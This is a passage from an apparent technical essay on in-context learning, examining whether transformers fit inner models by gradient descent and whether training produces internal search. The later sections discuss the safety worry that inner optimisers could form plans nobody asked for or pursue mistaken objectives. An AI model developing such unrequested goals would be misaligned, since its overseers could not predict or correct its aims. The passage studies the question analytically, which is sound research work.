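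Even with many examples, text predictors don't apply a reversed rule as accurately as the usual one. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), the open models LLaMA and Falcon usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with the usual ones when given as many examples as the tests allowed.

Reversed labels are still not a clean test of learning, because a model may already have learned the reversed task from sarcasm and games of opposites in web text. Suppose a model can only choose between the usual task and its reversal, starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the usual task, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to each label fitting the true task. Each label that fits the usual task multiplies the odds by 9, and each that fits the reversal divides them by 9. Random labels mostly cancel out, so sixteen of them would tip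 the odds towards the reversal in only about 4 per cent of prompts. Reversed labels all shift the odds the same way, and seven are enough to tip them, since $9^7$ is about 4.8 million. So a model could keep to the usual task when labels are random and switch when they are reversed, without learning anything new.

Meaningless labels make this explanation harder to defend, because the model can't already know what "foo" means as a label for film reviews. The Google researchers found that replacing "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar" hurt small models' performance badly but large models' very little. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights stayed near chance, while the one with 540 billion did clearly better.

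In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared the different kinds of label on 16 datasets, using GPT-3 and two families of open models. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for the smallest GPT-3 model, but it stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts lengthened. With abstract labels such as numbers, which the researchers reassigned for each prompt, accuracy rose with model size and prompt length. By 32 examples, the largest models scored well above their results with random labels. Pan and colleagues concluded that small models can already recognise tasks and that this ability hardly improves, while the ability to learn tasks appears with scale.

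Their definition of recognition is much narrower than the one implied by Xie and colleagues' model. Pan and colleagues call it recognition when

$$P(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = P(y \mid x, \text{inputs}, \text{labels})$$

meaning that shuffling the labels among the examples would not change the prediction. Everything that depends on the pairing counts as learning. By this standard, the recogniser above "learns" whenever reversed labels change its mind, though it only switches between two tasks it already knew.

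The abstract labels may also require less learning than they seem to. If a model can already tell good reviews from bad, the examples only need to show whether 0 or 1 means "good", which is one bit of information. Accuracy rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues admit that the models might be mapping the examples onto concepts from base training, which could count as an advanced form of recognition.

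In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities, in this narrower sense, also compete during base training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

### How many tasks it takes

Researchers can't be sure that a task is new to a large language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text. Raventós, Paul and colleagues avoided the problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) by training small transformers on numbers. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. An example consists of an input vector $x$ and a target $y$, which is $w \cdot x$ plus noise, and the network predicts each target from up to 15 earlier examples of the same task. During training, $w$ comes from a fixed set of $M$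 vectors, while each test task uses a newly drawn $w$.

The researchers could calculate the ideal predictor for either situation. One is a memoriser, which averages the $M$ training vectors and gives most weight to those that fit the examples best:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad c_i = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

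The other is a generaliser, which allows for every possible vector and amounts to a standard statistical method called ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and targets seen so far, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, which is 0.25 in the main experiments.

Suppose each task is a single number, the slope. The training tasks had slopes −1 and 1, and the new task has slope 2. The examples all have $x = 1$ and, with no noise, $y = 2$. The memoriser can never estimate a slope above 1. After $n$ examples, the generaliser estimates $2n/(n + 0.25)$, which is 1.6 after one example and 1.88 after four.

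Networks trained on up to 64 tasks behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. Networks trained on more tasks began to beat the memoriser on new tasks. Extra training data from the same tasks made a network more like the memoriser below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like the generaliser above it. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold rose only roughly in proportion to the length of $w$, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length.

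This result is surprising because the memoriser always has the lower expected loss on the training tasks, so a network that fully minimised its loss would be a memoriser. The networks above the threshold could handle new tasks only because training stopped short of that minimum and reached a solution that generalised better.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification problem, and on drawing balls from urns, where the generaliser simply counts colours, much as the ideal forecaster counts heads. In all three, they could describe a network's predictions as a blend of memoriser and generaliser. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the memoriser's share is $1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$, with

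$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)$$

$\Delta L$ is the memoriser's advantage in training loss, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex the memoriser is, which grows with the number of tasks it stores. The researchers estimated complexity from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data, adjusted by a fitted exponent. They fitted only three numbers in each setting (that exponent, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$), and the formula closely matched the networks' behaviour throughout training, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression.

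Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the loss term, so the network generalises. As training continues, the loss term grows. With a moderate number of tasks, the network eventually switches from learning a task from its prompt to recognising one it has memorised, and it loses much of its ability on new tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the earlier claim that networks above the threshold only move towards the generaliser. In their runs with many tasks, the networks moved towards both ideal predictors, but approached the memoriser faster. Raventós and colleagues had found that quadrupling the training time of their small networks did not move the threshold. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because the formula implies that the changeover time grows faster than the number of tasks and could become effectively infinite when the two predictors give nearly the same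 answers.

The effect of size is harder to explain, because wider networks memorised more in these experiments, whereas larger language models depended less on what they already knew. The difference may arise because web text contains far too many tasks for even a large model to store, but Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide such text into tasks, let alone count them.

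These networks were also tested only on new tasks of a familiar kind, all of them linear rules. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions outside its training. It performed poorly, apparently because it was selecting among the functions it had trained on. Much the same applies to the bandit agents, which trained on a single family of games.

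### A hundred examples of an unfamiliar puzzle

De Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) tested four large language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5) on nine artificial puzzles, using prompts of up to 100 examples. The models had to judge, for example, whether a string contains an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. The study collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. It deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the items, so a model that had learned a rule could score at most 95 per cent.

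Accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100 examples, as the learning hypothesis predicts. With enough examples, replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy only slightly, so the models must have been getting much of the task from the examples. But some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. In one maze puzzle with no instructions, average accuracy rose from 9 per cent with two examples to 77 per cent with 100. Guessing yes or no would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 9 per cent means that most answers were in the wrong format. Only the rise above 50 per cent is evidence that the models learned anything about mazes.

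The results also varied widely between similar puzzles. The best average score was 94 per cent for spotting a fixed pattern in a string but 61 per cent for checking a reversal. Simple conventional methods, such as decision trees, beat the models' average on some puzzles, though these methods were trained on 2,000 examples and the models saw at most 100. Accuracy fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples, and it fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

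De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. The standard is demanding, because it requires accuracy on inputs from any distribution, while learning theory normally requires it only on inputs from the same distribution as the examples. The study tested four models from 2023 and 2024 and left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but to remain uneven across tasks and sensitive to changes in the inputs.

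A similar mixture appears when the prompt contains patterns of random tokens, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) found that language models can follow such patterns, but less well when the tokens are rare. A general rule for copying patterns would work equally well with any tokens. The models therefore do more than recall their training text, but how well they follow a pattern still depends on that text.

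### New tasks without search

The regression networks show that a text predictor can do more than replay tasks stored in base training, since they trained only on prediction and solved tasks that were certainly new. The evidence for large language models is less clear, but long prompts and meaningless labels both produce improvements that are hard to explain by a fixed list of tasks. In 2020, many people dismissed GPT-3's inner learning as mere pattern extension. These results count against that description if it means replaying stored tasks. If it means applying a general procedure to whatever the context contains, it may well be accurate, but it then describes the bandit agents just as well.

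Even a perfect score on new tasks would not reveal an optimiser. In the one-number version of the regression problem, the generaliser's estimate is

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}$$

A network can compute this with two running sums and a division, without considering any other slope. The same $\hat w$ is also the slope that minimises

$$\sum_j (y_j - w x_j)^2 + \sigma^2 w^2$$

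so a different network could find it by trying out slopes and keeping the one with the lowest score. Only the network that tries out slopes is searching, but both would estimate 1.6 after one example and 1.88 after four.

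## Does a transformer minimise an inner loss while it reads?

Since 2022, several groups have tested whether a transformer holds a small model in its activations and fits it to the examples in its input by gradient descent. That model's error would be an inner loss, separate from the next-token loss that the transformer is trained to reduce.

### A gradient step in one layer

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and revises it layer by layer. Tokens exchange information through attention. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can see, which measures how well they match, and adds up the values in proportion to the matches. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax first turns the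 matches into positive shares that sum to 1. Linear attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, uses the raw dot products, so the layer adds

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

Now take a model with a single weight, which predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. Its squared error on the examples is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient of this loss is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore takes $w$ to $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for a new input $x_q$ becomes

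$$\eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i\, x_q$$

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that linear attention can compute exactly this sum when the key is $x_i$, the value is $\eta y_i$ and the query is $x_q$.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and $\eta = 0.2$. The gradient at zero is $-(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = -10$, so the step takes $w$ from 0 to 2 and the prediction is 6. The attention layer finds matches of $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, multiplies them by the values 0.4 and 0.8, and adds 1.2 and 4.8 to get 6. It never works out $w$ or the loss. (The 2023 paper averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so the same step would need $\eta = 0.4$.)

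The answer is right only because a step size of 0.2 happens to suit these inputs. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step size takes $w$ from 0 to 4, overshooting the best value of 2, and the loss stays at 20. A single layer has $\eta$ built into its weights and can't adjust it to the prompt, so training can only find a value that works well on average.

More layers allow more steps. In the construction, each layer also subtracts the small model's current prediction from each example's target, so the next layer fits the remainder. With the original examples and $\eta = 0.1$, the first layer takes $w$ to 1 and leaves targets of 1 and 2. The second layer adds 0.5 to $w$ and the third adds 0.25. The prediction for an input of 3 goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, halving the remaining distance to 6 each time.

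### What training finds

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each prompt had ten examples of a new linear rule, and each input was a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1. They then compared the layer with one step of gradient descent, using the best fixed step size, on 10,000 new problems.

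The trained layer and gradient descent had the same loss and made almost identical predictions. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights approximately matched those of the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When inputs were larger than those in training, the layer and gradient descent deteriorated to the same degree. The researchers also applied the layer 50 times in a row, which it had never done in training. With each update scaled to 0.75 of its size, the error fell steadily, as it did for gradient descent.

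This is strong evidence about a very small network. It is also less surprising than it sounds, because a single linear attention layer can do little more than add up products of the examples and the query. *Context Collapse* summarises a related proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best such layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the directions of the input before stepping.

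Plain gradient descent no longer matched trained networks with more layers, because the networks did better. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described them well. Plain gradient descent is slow when inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others, since a step small enough for the first is too small for the second. GD++ shrinks the inputs along the directions where they vary most. A network that used the same layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly. A network with five different layers matched it only after the researchers fitted a separate step size and amount of shrinkage for each layer, and they could no longer average the two sets of weights without raising the loss. A match is easier to get with ten adjustable numbers, especially when the researchers chose the algorithm after a simpler one had failed. But GD++ also predicted the networks' behaviour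 on unfamiliar inputs fairly well.

Softmax attention was harder to reconcile with gradient descent. When a match $m$ is small, its softmax share is roughly proportional to $1 + m$, so every example contributes a constant amount that is not part of the gradient step. One softmax head (one set of queries, keys and values) could not reproduce gradient descent. Two heads can cancel the constant by subtraction, since $(1 + m) - (1 - m) = 2m$. Trained layers with two heads learned weights of this kind and came much closer, though they still had difficulty reaching gradient descent's loss. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, also made the agreement with gradient descent worse.

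### An inner loss for sequences

In those experiments, every training problem was a set of examples followed by a question, so training directly demanded learning from examples. Language models have no such training. In their later study of number sequences, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only to predict what comes next. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, a random matrix that turned one element into the next, plus some noise. The proposed inner loss after $t$ elements is

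$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \frac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the small model's guess at the hidden matrix. It measures how well $\Phi$ would have predicted each element of the sequence from the one before.

To reduce this loss, the network first has to pair each element with its successor, since they arrive as separate tokens. The trained networks did this in their first layer. From the second layer on, their softmax attention behaved almost linearly when each element was a long enough list of numbers. The researchers showed this by replacing one layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it, which made little difference except in the first layer.

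A single linear layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. Deeper networks seemed to deal with the fixed step size. In the one-number case, the ideal step size is $1/\sum_i x_i^2$, which is 0.2 for the inputs 1 and 2 but 0.1 for 1 and 3. The algorithm that best described the deeper networks uses its layers to approximate this division, or its matrix equivalent, and then needs only one gradient step. The error of three- and seven-layer networks fell along the sequence almost exactly as it did for three and seven rounds of this algorithm. The researchers tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks, so the agreement is more convincing than the one for GD++.

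With that division, however, the gradient step gives the same formula as the generaliser in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, a generaliser they described as ridge regression. So the better the deep networks get, the harder it is to tell whether they are descending a loss or computing a known solution by successive approximation.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out gradient descent and can also update an exact ridge regression solution one example at a time. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless linear regression problems and compared its predictions with those of several standard methods. The predictions agreed closely with exact least squares and much less with a single gradient step. The best-fitting method changed with the depth of the network and the noise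 in the data.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small separate networks that read a chosen quantity from the activations. The probes could recover the estimated weights from late layers, along with sums of products of the inputs, which a least-squares calculation needs. They call this evidence preliminary. An exact formula and an iterative method could both produce these quantities, and the translation experiments on bandit networks showed that even an untrained network's memory can contain quantities it never learned to use.

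### When training does not get there

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* proves that a single linear layer learns to take one gradient step if the starting values of each sequence meet a certain condition, which independent values with a mean of zero satisfy. The proof also assumes that the weights start in a convenient arrangement, though simulations that started with ordinary random weights gave similar results.

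The layer that training finds can still be a poor predictor. If the starting values follow a normal distribution, its predictions average only a fifth of the true next values, however long the context. The reason is again the fixed step size. In these sequences each coordinate keeps the same size $r$ throughout, and with a long context the layer predicts $c\,r^2$ times the truth, where $c$ is the step size. The right $c$ would be $1/r^2$, which differs from sequence to sequence. Training has to choose one value, and it chooses the one that minimises the average of

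$$(c\,r^2 - 1)^2\, r^2$$

The solution is the average of $r^4$ divided by the average of $r^6$. For a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, that is $3\sigma^4 / (15\sigma^6) = 1/(5\sigma^2)$. Since $r^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, on average the prediction is one fifth of the true value. Sequences with large values dominate the squared error, so training produces a step far too small for most of the others.

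If every sequence instead starts with a vector of ones, training does not lead to plain gradient descent, and simulations suggest that it finds a preconditioned version. So even for the simplest network in this literature, the claim that "transformers learn by gradient descent" is provable for some data but false for other data.

### The claim about GPT

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) made a much bolder claim, that real language models learn from prompts by implicitly fine-tuning themselves. (Fine-tuning means training the weights further on new examples.) The argument starts from an ordinary linear layer with weights $W_0$. After gradient descent on inputs $x_i$, its output for a query $q$ is

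$$W_0\,q + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot q)$$

where $e_i$ is the scaled error signal for input $i$. The second term has the form of linear attention, with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Running the equation backwards turns any linear attention layer into a layer that gradient descent has updated.

But the equation holds whatever the values are, even if they aren't the errors of anything, so a network with random weights would satisfy it too. Applying the claim to GPT requires evidence that the updates resemble those of actual fine-tuning. As evidence, the 2022 paper compared how examples in the prompt changed each attention layer's output with how fine-tuning on the same examples changed it, and found the two changes more similar than expected by chance.

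Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found two faults in the original study. First, the study calculated its similarity score from normalised outputs, which can make unrelated changes look alike. Two random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original output, would score 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Second, the study did not compare its results with those of an untrained model, which cannot learn from prompts.

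With the normalisation removed, the changes in attention output scored an average of 0.09 over five datasets in both the trained model and an untrained one. The trained model scored higher on a corrected measure of where the model directs its attention, at 0.22 against 0.15, but most of that difference came from one dataset. So there is little sign that prompts affect a language model in the way fine-tuning does.

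The transformer's structure is another reason for doubt. In fine-tuning, the gradient for an early layer depends on what all the later layers do with its output. This can't happen while a transformer reads a prompt, because information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. Deutch and colleagues tried fine-tuning each layer on its own loss. This raised the average scores over six datasets from 0.10 to 0.17 and from 0.27 to 0.34, but they were still low.

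The constructions prove that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguished this from the claim that the weights of real language models do so, which they tested on LLaMA-7B, an open base model, with up to eight examples per prompt. Prompting and fine-tuning changed the model's next-token probabilities in different ways, and prompting usually gave better accuracy. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached only 36 to 49 per cent accuracy on four datasets. It needed 512 examples to reach 65 to 75 per cent, which was comparable to prompting with far fewer.

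Shen and colleagues also argued from the order of the examples. Order makes no difference to gradient descent on a whole batch, which adds up the errors, but it considerably affects a language model's predictions. Deutch and colleagues replied that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time. But Shen and colleagues had already tested two such variants, and the model's predictions depended more on order than either variant's did.

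Shen and colleagues' argument from the weights is weaker. The key and query matrices in the 2023 construction are more than 99.99 per cent zeros, and LLaMA's are far less sparse. But only the product of the two matrices has to match the construction, and many pairs of dense matrices have a sparse product. Shen and colleagues also could not test every part of LLaMA that might contain a small inner model, so they tried fine-tuning a few likely parts. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that a language model fine-tunes itself as it reads. They leave open whether it fits a small model somewhere in its activations, though it isn't obvious what that small model would be for a prompt about capital cities.

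### Looking things up

Induction heads are a rival explanation of in-context learning, with better support in language models. Olsson and colleagues described them in 2022 as a circuit of two attention layers. The first layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The second finds earlier places in the text that resemble the current one and predicts whatever came next there. They also found that language models' in-context learning improved around when this circuit appeared during training.

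A soft version of the circuit averages over everything that came next, giving more weight to closer matches:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i y_i\,\frac{e^{\beta x_i x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j x_q}}$$

A large $\beta$ puts almost all the weight on the best match. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the resulting answers are quite different from those of gradient descent.

| Method | Query 3 | Query −3 |
|---|---|---|
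| One gradient step, $\eta = 0.2$ | 6 | −6 |
| Three gradient steps, $\eta = 0.1$ | 5.25 | −5.25 |
| Lookup, $\beta = 1$ | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The lookup method can only blend answers it has already seen, so its prediction never goes above 4 or below 2. It also gets worse as inputs become longer lists of numbers, because close matches become rare. Least squares does not get worse in the same way. Von Oswald and colleagues used this difference, and the fact that their networks' later layers were nearly linear, to argue that their sequence predictors were not just looking up answers. They suggest that the copying step in an induction head is the first stage of a larger circuit that then fits a model.

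That may be true of smooth sequences of numbers, but for a great deal of text, looking up earlier text is the right method. After "Mrs Dalloway said she would buy the flowers herself", a second "Mrs" is a good reason to predict "Dalloway", and no blend of other names would be better. A language model could use both methods, and the evidence from artificial regression problems doesn't show how often it uses either.

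*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) and work by Todd and colleagues on "function vectors" offer another explanation, in which the network compresses the examples into a single vector that steers it to perform the task. This fits task recognition well, since for a prompt that pairs countries with capitals, the vector would stand for "give the capital" and the facts would come from the weights.

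A task vector does not rule out gradient descent, however. It describes what the network has stored, and either gradient descent or lookup could have produced it. The estimated weights that Akyürek and colleagues read out of their regression network are also a compact summary of the task.

### Every prompt is a weight update

More recent work has made the link between prompts and weight changes exact, at the cost of making it less informative. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary layer with weights $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query without the prompt and $a'$ the output with it. Then the prompt has exactly the same effect as removing it and changing the weights by

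$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

This is easy to check with single numbers. If $W = 2$ and the prompt raises the attention output from 3 to 4.5, the next layer receives $2 \times 4.5 = 9$. Without the prompt, a weight of 3 would give the same result, $3 \times 3 = 9$. The formula gives $\Delta W = 2 \times 1.5 / 3 = 1$, which raises the weight from 2 to 3.

Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a series of weight changes, though the computer never carries them out. Dherin and colleagues write this series as gradient descent with a loss that differs at every step, and they acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra. Any series of changes $G_i$ is gradient descent if the loss at step $i$ is $-\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$, where $h$ is the step size. The result therefore holds for every prompt, and for untrained networks. If such a result were enough for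 inner optimisation, a network with random weights reading random text would be an inner optimiser.

In experiments on a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced test error in a similar way. This is evidence of learning that the algebra alone does not provide, but it again comes from a network trained on exactly this kind of problem. The exact weight change also depends on the query, so the same examples correspond to different weights for each query. Dherin and colleagues approximated these changes with a single fixed change that worked on new queries, at least in a one-layer network.

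In a transformer with the usual skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, their equation splits the prompt's effect into a change in weights and an added vector. This vector resembles the task vectors that other researchers had found. So the rival explanations that the prompt updates the weights and that it creates a vector can both accurately describe the same computation.

### One sum, two descriptions

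The same problem affects even the best evidence for gradient descent. In the worked example, the layer computes

$$0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$$

The layer can be described as taking a gradient step to a slope of 2 and applying that slope to 3. It can also be described as looking up the stored answers 2 and 4 and weighting them by similarity to the query (3 and 6 respectively), which statisticians call kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent for a single layer, with or without softmax. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) combines them in its title, which proposes that transformers may learn to classify by "kernel gradient descent".

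Von Oswald and colleagues reply that the lookup description is too limited for several layers, which seems right. In the three-layer example, the second layer works on targets of 1 and 2, the errors left by the first layer. A network that repeatedly computes the error of its current fit on the examples and corrects the fit does something a single lookup does not. It also comes much closer to search, as the 2019 definition describes it, than anything the bandit experiments of 2016 and 2018 demonstrated, although it was those experiments that safety researchers took as a warning.

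Whether it meets the definition is still debatable, for the same reasons as with a single step. Each layer halves the gap, so the result after $k$ layers is also just a fixed formula, $6\,(1 - 0.5^k)$. Describing this as optimisation is useful only if it predicts something new, as it did when the single trained layer kept reducing the error over 50 repetitions. Nobody has reported a comparable result for a language model reading ordinary text.

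### What the inner loss is about

Suppose a text predictor does minimise $L_t(\Phi)$ as it reads. Everything in that loss except $\Phi$ comes from text the network has already received, so the network can reduce the loss only by finding a better description of that text. Even if it minimised the loss perfectly, it would only be fitting a curve to that text.

Gradient descent on an inner loss $L_t$ does not push a network to write text that is easier to predict. When a predictor writes, its output becomes part of the text it has to fit, and a sequence of zeros would be very easy to fit. But gradient descent on $L_t$ adjusts $\Phi$ while holding the sequence fixed, without computing how the loss would change if the next element were different. The multi-layer construction does alter the targets, but only the network's internal copies of them, to keep track of the remaining error. Similarly,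 an inner loss about reward does not push a network to seek more reward. Temporal-difference learning, for example, corrects forecasts of future reward, and lowering the forecast error is a different aim from getting more reward.

An inner loss of this kind can still differ from what the task requires. Von Oswald and colleagues found this when they gave their sequence predictors ordinary regression problems, written as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The networks had learned to link every element to the next one, so they correctly linked $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$, but also linked $y_1$ to the unrelated $x_2$. A prompt with $n$ examples contains $n - 1$ of these false links. The networks still improved as they read, but their estimates were worse than they could have been, and the error rose at first. Adding a trained separator token between the examples removed much of the problem.

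Formally, this resembles the maze agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. But the agent's mistaken objective and the sequence predictor's mistaken inner loss rank different things, so the agent goes to the wrong place, while the predictor makes a worse estimate of the next number.

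## Does either kind of training produce internal search?

A network can learn from its input, and perhaps even fit a small model to it by gradient descent, without comparing plans. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions under which they expected training to produce a network that compares plans. Researchers have since looked for this kind of search in game-playing networks and language models.

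### Who does the selecting

Good behaviour in a varied world requires a lot of selection, because most possible policies are useless. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Base training can do the selecting in advance by tuning the weights, or it can produce a network that does some of the selecting during use.

Their toy model has $N$ situations, each needing a completely different policy, and a base optimiser with $P$ bits to spend. A network that can do $x$ bits of its own selecting costs $f(x)$ bits to find. Base training spreads what is left evenly over the situations, while the network can direct all of its $x$ bits at the one it is in. If training maximises the selection available in each situation, it will choose

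$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad f(x) \le P$$

If $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the slope of the expression is $1 - 2x/N$. The best $x$ is therefore $N/2$, up to a cap of 10, where building the inner selector uses the whole budget.

| Situations, $N$ | Best $x$ | Bits per situation | Bits per situation if $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
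| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

With two situations, an inner selector is hardly worth having. With a thousand, almost everything depends on it.

The smooth cost function leaves out the possibility that half a search algorithm may be no use at all. Suppose instead that any inner selection takes 60 bits to set up, plus $x^2$. Then the best $x$ stays at zero up to 15 situations and jumps to 6.3 at 16. Gradient descent moves in small steps and may never make such a jump, even where it would help. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability.

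The model's count of bits also doesn't depend on how the network gets them. A bandit player that uses its running counts to settle on the best of eight arms has done three bits of selecting, possibly without comparing any plans. So the argument gives a stronger reason to expect adaptation during use than to expect search. It applies to GPT-3 at least as well as to the bandit agents, because GPT-3's training was much more varied. The examples in the 2019 paper that point most clearly to search are chess, Go and shogi, where nearly every position is new and the best programs of the time relied on a hand-written tree search.

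### Compression, people, memory and time

Besides variety, another condition in the 2019 paper is pressure to compress. The list of turns that solves a long maze takes more space than a short program that can solve any maze, so training that favours simple networks might find the program even if it uses only one maze. Text prediction creates a lot of this pressure, because no network can store a separate response to every possible page. In reinforcement learning, the pressure depends on the game. Two counts per arm are already about as compact as a bandit policy can be, whereas a table of good chess moves would be far too large to store.

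The strongest reason to expect internal search from text prediction is that it requires modelling people. Text predictors train almost entirely on human behaviour, which bandit agents never encounter. A network that can work out what someone will do to get what they want might reuse that machinery for its own choices. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might even require running something like human judgment, including its motives.

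Memory helps a search store intermediate results. The recurrent agents have such a memory, and GPT-3 can reuse what it computed for earlier tokens. A penalty on running time discourages search because it favours rules prepared in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimiser. GPT-3 has a fixed number of layers, so any search it runs for a single prediction has to be shallow, though it could be broad.

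In the 2020 exchange, Evan Hubinger thought that language modelling has everything needed to produce inner optimisers. This is reasonable as far as variety, compression and the modelling of people are concerned, but the limit on serial computation makes it less certain. Favourable conditions also can't show that search improves text prediction, and whether it does became a separate dispute.

### Cheddar is orange

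One argument from 2020 was that predicting the next word rewards looking further ahead. For example, the training text might include a comic poem about cheese in rhyming couplets, and the network has reached "Cheddar is". The obvious next word is "orange", but almost nothing rhymes with it, so a network that looked ahead to the rhyme would give it a lower probability. The poem continues with "marigold", which the poet rhymes with "too old".

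Beam search, a standard method for generating text, extends several partial continuations at once and keeps the most probable. A network that did something similar internally would find few good ways to continue from "orange" and many from "marigold". It would then give a higher probability to the word that actually came next, so gradient descent would favour this kind of search. The worry was that a network might later use the same ability to solve other problems, such as finding a forced win in a chess puzzle, and eventually to make plans that nobody had asked for.

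Critics replied that an ideal next-word predictor has nothing to gain, since its probability for each word already takes account of everything that might follow. In one respect the point holds for imperfect predictors too. If a network multiplies its probability for a word $w$ by its own probabilities for each continuation $c$, and adds up the results, it gets back what it started with:

$$\sum_c P(w)\,P(c \mid w) = P(w)$$

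Beam search gives a different answer only because it discards most continuations. Look-ahead can improve a forecast only if it has a further standard for judging the continuations.

Rhyme could be such a standard. With invented numbers, say that the network first gives "orange" a probability of 0.6 and "marigold" 0.02. It is sure that the couplet will rhyme, and it finds a rhyme in 5 per cent of continuations from "orange" and 50 per cent from "marigold". The odds in favour of "orange" then fall from 30 to 1 to

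$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.02 \times 0.5} = 3$$

A network that reached this result by trying out continuations and checking whether they rhyme would be searching. But it could reach the same result without search if it had learned in base training that "orange" is hard to rhyme, which takes one stored number. Defenders of the argument accepted that an ideal predictor gains nothing from search. They said they were concerned with imperfect predictors, for which a rough search might be the easiest improvement to find.

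Another objection was that text soon becomes unpredictable. People write things down because readers couldn't have worked them out from the previous paragraph, and the preceding text doesn't establish for certain who is writing. The opening of an essay allows thousands of good continuations, whereas a chess position determines which continuations are good. This is a strong objection to long look-ahead but a much weaker one to short look-ahead, which English constantly requires. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word.

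### Predicting people who have goals

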